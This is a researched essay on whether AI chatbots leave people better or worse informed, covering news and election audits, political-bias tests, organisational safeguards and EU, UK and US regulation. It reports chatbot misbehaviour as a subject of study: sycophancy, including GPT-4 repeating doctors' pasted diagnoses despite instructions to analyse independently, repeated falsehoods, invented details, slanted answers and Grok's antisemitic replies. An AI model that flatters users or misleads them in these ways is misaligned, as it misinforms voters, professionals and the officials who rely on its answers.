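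Tools built to inform people about politics may do better than general chatbots. A Stanford team gave voters in California and Texas an AI guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a non-partisan reference site. Those who used it rated it accurate and unbiased, according to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. Users of a prototype in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) said it improved their understanding of politics. Both results are users' own assessments, not direct measures of accuracy.

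The philosopher Dan Williams, among others, argues more broadly that chatbots pull public opinion towards experts and away from extremes. Social media tends to reward whatever attracts attention, which is often outrage. AI companies have stronger reasons to avoid embarrassing falsehoods, because they sell to businesses and answer in their own name. They also train their models on scientific papers and reference works, along with everything else. A person who used to learn about vaccines from a stranger's video might now get a free, patient explanation of something close to the medical consensus.

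This is plausible for vaccines, and AISI's trials are consistent with it. It is less plausible where experts disagree or where the dispute is about values. Models that repeat an expert consensus will also repeat its mistakes to everyone at once. Models also aren't reliably moderate. The Princeton team's AI judges rated only 30 per cent of ChatGPT's election answers as roughly neutral before the vote and 36 per cent after it. However, a slanted answer about tariffs, for example, may still be accurate.

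AI can also help people who disagree find a position they share. Tessler and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system chooses the draft with the best predicted rankings across the group. The members criticise this draft, and the system revises it.

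In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements gave some weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. However, the system is designed to produce agreement and doesn't check whether what people agree on is true, so a group that starts with a shared false belief could end up endorsing a better-written version of it.

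### Accurate compared with what?

Results look much worse in audits of news answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. The most common was sourcing: 31 per cent of answers had serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions. Twenty per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, mainly because of its sourcing.

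The 45 per cent figure is therefore not an error rate, because an answer can be entirely true and still fail for crediting the wrong outlet. This mistake is a real fault because it makes the answer harder to check, but it doesn't by itself give the reader a false belief. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for their audience, so they have some interest in the outcome.

NewsGuard tests the narrower question of whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are already circulating. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) notes that they did so in 35 per cent of responses in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. But the chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, so the share of responses that debunked the falsehood also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Among only the questions they answered,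 the rate of repetition rose less, from about 26 to 35 per cent.

Chatbots' answers about elections show some sign of improvement. In early 2024, researchers and election officials rated more than half of the answers from five models inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters from polls* (2024). Two years later, CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reported that chatbots were avoiding some of those obvious errors but still gave a less complete picture than state and local sources.

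Few of these audits applied the same test to what people would otherwise read. NPR's test of foreign falsehoods did, and chatbots did better than search engines. In a 2005 study of 14 American newspapers, Scott Maier asked people quoted in news stories to check them, and they found at least one error in 61 per cent. Many of the errors were minor or matters of opinion, so the figure isn't comparable with the broadcasters' 45 per cent, but it does show that a strict enough reader can find fault with a large share of ordinary journalism.

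Whether a chatbot makes people better informed depends on what they would have done without it. Innovating for the Public Good found chatbot accuracy of roughly 86 per cent on questions about how to vote. Suppose the county's official website is right 99 per cent of the time, and people who don't look anything up are right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who asks the chatbot instead of visiting the website then loses 13 percentage points of accuracy, while someone who would otherwise have guessed gains 26. On these figures, the chatbot makes its users better informed overall only if fewer than two-thirds of them would have visited the website. Researchers know little about what chatbots replace, so they can't yet do this calculation with real numbers.

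### Sceptics and their critics

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, but that most people saw few of them, and the minority who looked for them could already find plenty. More falsehoods, or more convincing ones, would therefore change little. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case after the 2026 midterms in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, noting that the predicted disruption had not occurred in 2024 or 2026.

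Public caution gives the sceptics some further support. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 per cent of American adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, and 63 per cent were uncomfortable using one to choose a candidate.

Some experts CNA interviewed replied that covert operations may come to light much later, and that the lasting harm may be division and distrust. The first point is fair but cannot be tested yet. The second needs evidence that AI made people less trusting than they would have been without it.

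A better reply to the sceptics is that they mostly write about propaganda people come across, whereas people go to chatbots for answers. Demand for conspiracy theories may be limited, but millions of people need to know when to register to vote. Someone who asks a chatbot has no reason to suspect a wrong date. The Cato Institute's claim that voters are "quite discerning" is also hard to reconcile with experiments in which people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers.

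The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the effect. None of the evidence from the midterms shows that chatbots changed the outcome of a race, and the trials in Britain found that people learned from them. But people also argued for years about whether social media harmed or helped democracy before anyone ran a large trial. In 2018, Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before that year's midterm elections. Those users ended up knowing less about the news and holding less polarised views. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with chatbots.

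## What reduces the risk, and how well?

Most of the remedies researchers have tested are meant to help people in organisations catch a model's mistakes. There is less evidence on how to stop many users from receiving the same mistake, and almost none on whether government rules have made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

### Deciding before consulting the model

One common proposal is for staff to record their own judgment before they see the model's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a procedure in which software hides the model's answer until the accountant has entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. For example, a planning officer who has already written that bats probably roost in a forest should notice if the model's answer reports none. But the paper leaves open whether this would work, because people may also cling to their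 own first answer, even if it is wrong.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion before forming a view. But less deference doesn't always mean better decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the model from the start scored 85 per cent on average. Those who answered first and then consulted it averaged 82 per cent, up from 75 per cent before they saw its answer.

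That 3-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the model from the start scored about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Answering first also added 57 seconds to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. That increase could be due to chance too, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

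These results mostly show the precaution's downside when the model is good. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, and nobody had planted errors in its answers, so the doctors had little to gain from answering first. Doctors who did answer first pasted their answers into the chat, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the doctor's answers were left out. An office that adopts this step should keep the officer's judgment out of the chat.

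*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay, simulated an organisation of 200 people. Having staff record their own judgments before consulting the AI reduced losses in the worst quarters by 36 per cent, but it also reduced output by 12 per cent. It helped least where staff were less accurate than the AI even on tasks the AI did badly. The percentages depend on the essay's assumptions, but it makes sense that a person's own judgment helps only if it contains something the model lacks.

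### Sources, records and responsibility

Requiring a source for every factual claim should expose fabrications, provided someone opens the source. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any system tested. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which checking the sources made people better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Merely seeing that there were sources made them more confident.

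*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments like these and found that citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. But citations can also mislead. The dermatology physicians in the trial by Chanda and colleagues usually gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. Anyone who cites a source in a memo should therefore have to open it and copy out the passage that supports the claim, not just link to it.

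Staff can also log which model they used, what they asked and which parts of a document came from the answer. No trial seems to have measured whether such logs make documents more accurate. Logs are mainly useful after something goes wrong. West Midlands Police took four months to tell its chief constable where the invented match had come from, when he could have found out from a log in minutes. The force later suspended its use of Copilot, but a ban gives anyone who keeps using a model a reason to hide it.

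Each check also needs a named person responsible for it. Courts and tribunals already hold organisations and professionals responsible. Blanchard and colleagues cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for misleading information from its chatbot, and cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations.

Responsibility gives people a reason to check, but the evidence suggests that motivation only partly solves the problem. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when given money and immediate feedback, but they still accepted most of it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, in which paying for accuracy made people follow the AI less and answer more accurately, but only modestly increased their willingness to leave a question unanswered. A form with a box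 marked "not established" might make that easier, though nobody seems to have tested one.

### A briefing in three stages

In the council's case, the three stages are the officer's memo, her manager's briefing and the councillors' decision notice. The memo took 65 minutes when the officer checked all 20 claims in the model's draft. It would take 25 minutes if she instead spent five minutes noting her own view and the considerations she expects to matter, five minutes generating the draft, and 15 minutes finding sources for the five claims on which her recommendation depends.

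This leaves 15 claims unchecked. If one claim in 50 is false, about a quarter of memos will still contain a false claim among those 15. She should delete all 15 or mark them as unchecked, so that nobody later builds an argument on them.

Her manager then keeps the source beside each of the five important claims and checks his wording against it rather than against her memo. That should stop "no roosts found in 2021" from becoming "no bats on the site". Before the vote, a named committee clerk confirms that every factual claim in the draft decision notice still has a source, and tells councillors which claims first came from a model.

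The officer should catch the invented survey at the first stage, because she has no document to open. If she misses it, the manager and the clerk will each look for the same document. A slanted memo could pass all these checks, and only the officer's own list is likely to reveal the slant. If she wrote "endangered species" on it before opening the chatbot, she can see that the draft gives them half a sentence.

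### Asking a second model

An office could also put each question to a second model and investigate whenever the two disagree. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose each model is wrong on a share p of yes-or-no questions, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The second model exposes a mistake by the first only if the second is right. The share of the first model's mistakes that it exposes is therefore

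[p − p² − ρp(1 − p)] / p = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

The table shows what happens over 1,000 questions if each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreements to investigate | Mistakes by the first model that come to light | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 63 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 36 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 9 | 91 |

Measured error correlations are often high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between the errors in two answers was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for the same model. By the variance formula for correlated estimates, two answers are worth 1.26 independent answers if they come from different models and 1.05 if they come from the same one. At a correlation of 0.59, adding more models would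 never raise the total above about 1.7 independent answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of models that judge other models' work.

Checking an answer against a second model works somewhat better on questions with many possible answers, because two wrong models may give different answers. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that failed a question mostly chose the same wrong option.

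It's less clear whether buying a second model from another company helps. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but the study of rough estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and others. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a question that a mixed group of models averaging 72 per cent accuracy got right and a group averaging 81 per cent got wrong. An office should therefore choose a second model partly for how its mistakes differ from the first's, which it can test on old cases with known answers.

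One trial found a benefit from using extra models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

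The traffic light was probably more useful with planted errors than it would be in practice. There was no particular reason for the three models to share those errors, but they may well share the ones ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Keeping evidence that no model has handled

A less accurate check can be more useful than a second model if its mistakes are independent of the first model's. Suppose an ecologist who visits each site is wrong 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as the model. She would still catch 80 of the model's 100 mistakes, compared with 36 for a second model whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's. She would also wrongly contradict the model on 180 other questions, so someone would have to settle 260 disagreements. Her visits are therefore worthwhile for decisions that are hard to reverse, but not for routine ones.

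Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience, along with technical systems that record where information came from. A council could get evidence that doesn't pass through a model from site visits, original survey records and phone calls to people who were there. Gathering such evidence is the only remedy here that clearly weakens the feedback loop, because it keeps supplying observations that don't derive from earlier model outputs. But it is expensive, and an organisation that adopts a model to save money will be tempted to cut the site visits first.

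### What developers can change

Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 scored about two-thirds lower than GPT-4o on an internal test of sycophantic answers. Naveed and Fain also reduced sycophancy by instructing a model to put accuracy first, but users liked that version least.

Röttger and colleagues found a similar conflict in writing assistance. When writers chose among several AI drafts, the AI exaggerated their political extremity by 3.4 points instead of 7.4. But the writers also seemed less confident and less clear than they did with the usual AI drafts, and the share who preferred the AI's version to their own fell from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent.

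Developers can also show how certain an answer is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer checked outside sources less when the model was right than when it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that telling users where a system tends to fail helped them catch errors in three fields. Neither approach helps much with a misconception that the model states with high confidence and its developer hasn't discovered.

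Anthropic and xAI publish some of their system prompts, which lets outsiders look for instructions that would slant answers. But xAI's promise to publish prompts didn't prevent Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, and a published prompt doesn't show how a model was tuned.

### Tests of even-handedness

Developers have begun to publish tests of political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic gave several models 1,350 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair were for the same kind of help, but they took opposing political positions. A model then graded whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic designed the test and used Claude as the main grader, but it published the method so that others could repeat the test.

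A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less political bias than its predecessors on roughly 500 questions. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers must be higher, because most of ChatGPT's answers had nothing to do with politics.

These tests mostly treat neutrality as giving both sides equal help. Neutrality could also mean that a model's answers follow the evidence, even when the evidence favours one side. The two standards conflict when a user asks for essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism. A third standard is whether people of different parties see a model as fair. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models, and both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as leaning left.

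Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that complete political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. The dispute has commercial consequences now that the US government requires "ideological neutrality" in the models it buys. Developers could reduce the confusion by reporting separate scores for equal help, factual accuracy and perceived fairness. A model with a perfect score for equal help could still leave the endangered species out of a summary, because that request has no opposing version to compare it with.

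### Why warnings and labels do little

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. One such notice did not change how medical students responded to ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the falsehoods they read.

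A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are false and checking any claim takes three minutes. Someone who checks all 1,000 spends 150 minutes for each false claim she finds. If a more specific warning marked 100 of the claims, including ten of the false ones, she could check only those and spend 30 minutes for each false claim she found, but she would miss the other ten.

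A reader who believes a warning about slant may still not know what to correct, because the warning doesn't supply the arguments or products that the model played down. People in the co-writing experiments shifted their views just as much when researchers told them that the assistant was biased, and labels barely reduced purchases of sponsored books. Some users may also accept the distortion because they like the rest of the text, as many writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues seem to have done.

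### What governments require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers of the most advanced models who sign that chapter agree to assess and reduce the risk of "harmful manipulation", which roughly means using a model strategically to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber attacks and loss of control.

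This definition covers a chatbot that someone deploys to mislead voters, but probably not a model that accidentally gives 100 councils the same wrong answer, since nobody is being strategic. Hatmi points out a similar gap in the Act, which addresses human oversight of individual decisions but not the shared errors that arise when thousands of organisations use one model.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). From the same date, users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code explains how to comply (EPR, *Commission Publishes Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-generated Content*, 2026).

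The labelling duty has a large exception. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that the duty applies only to text without human review or editorial control. A council's decision notice could go out unlabelled once an official had reviewed it, even if the official missed the invented survey. Closing this exception might not help much, though, because labels achieve little.

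Rules for public bodies tend to cover official systems and miss casual use. British government departments, but not local councils or police forces, must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. American federal agencies must test and supervise AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Both rules would probably miss an officer who asks a chatbot one question while writing a memo, and would have missed the Copilot search in Birmingham.

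By the end of 2026, nobody seemed to have published evidence that any of these European, British or American rules had made beliefs or official decisions more accurate. The powers under the European rules were only a few months old. Hatmi cites a discouraging precedent, a study that found 4.6 per cent compliance with New York City's law on auditing hiring algorithms.

### What researchers would need to see

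Outside auditors can estimate how often a model gets a question wrong by asking it repeatedly, but only the companies know how many people ask that question. Estimating how many people receive a particular wrong answer requires both numbers. For each model, the expected number is the number of people who ask the question multiplied by the share of the time the model gives that answer, and the total is the sum across all models. If 200 people ask a question that a model gets wrong 50 per cent of the time, its wrong answers could misinform about 100 of them, whereas a 2 per cent error rate on a question that 5 million people ask could leave about 100,000 misinformed.

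To monitor shared errors, researchers would need every company to count questions by topic, using the same categories. They would also need random samples of answers without personal details, each with its date, the versions of the model and system prompt, and any web pages the model retrieved. To find out whether users believed the answers, they would have to survey users who consented. Companies have good reasons to protect private conversations, but researchers could work on the companies' own secure systems and publish only totals for large groups. The EU's Digital Services Act, which already lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines, could serve as a template.

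An organisation can begin by checking a random sample of its own documents. If it thoroughly checks 60 randomly chosen memos and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of its memos contains a serious error.
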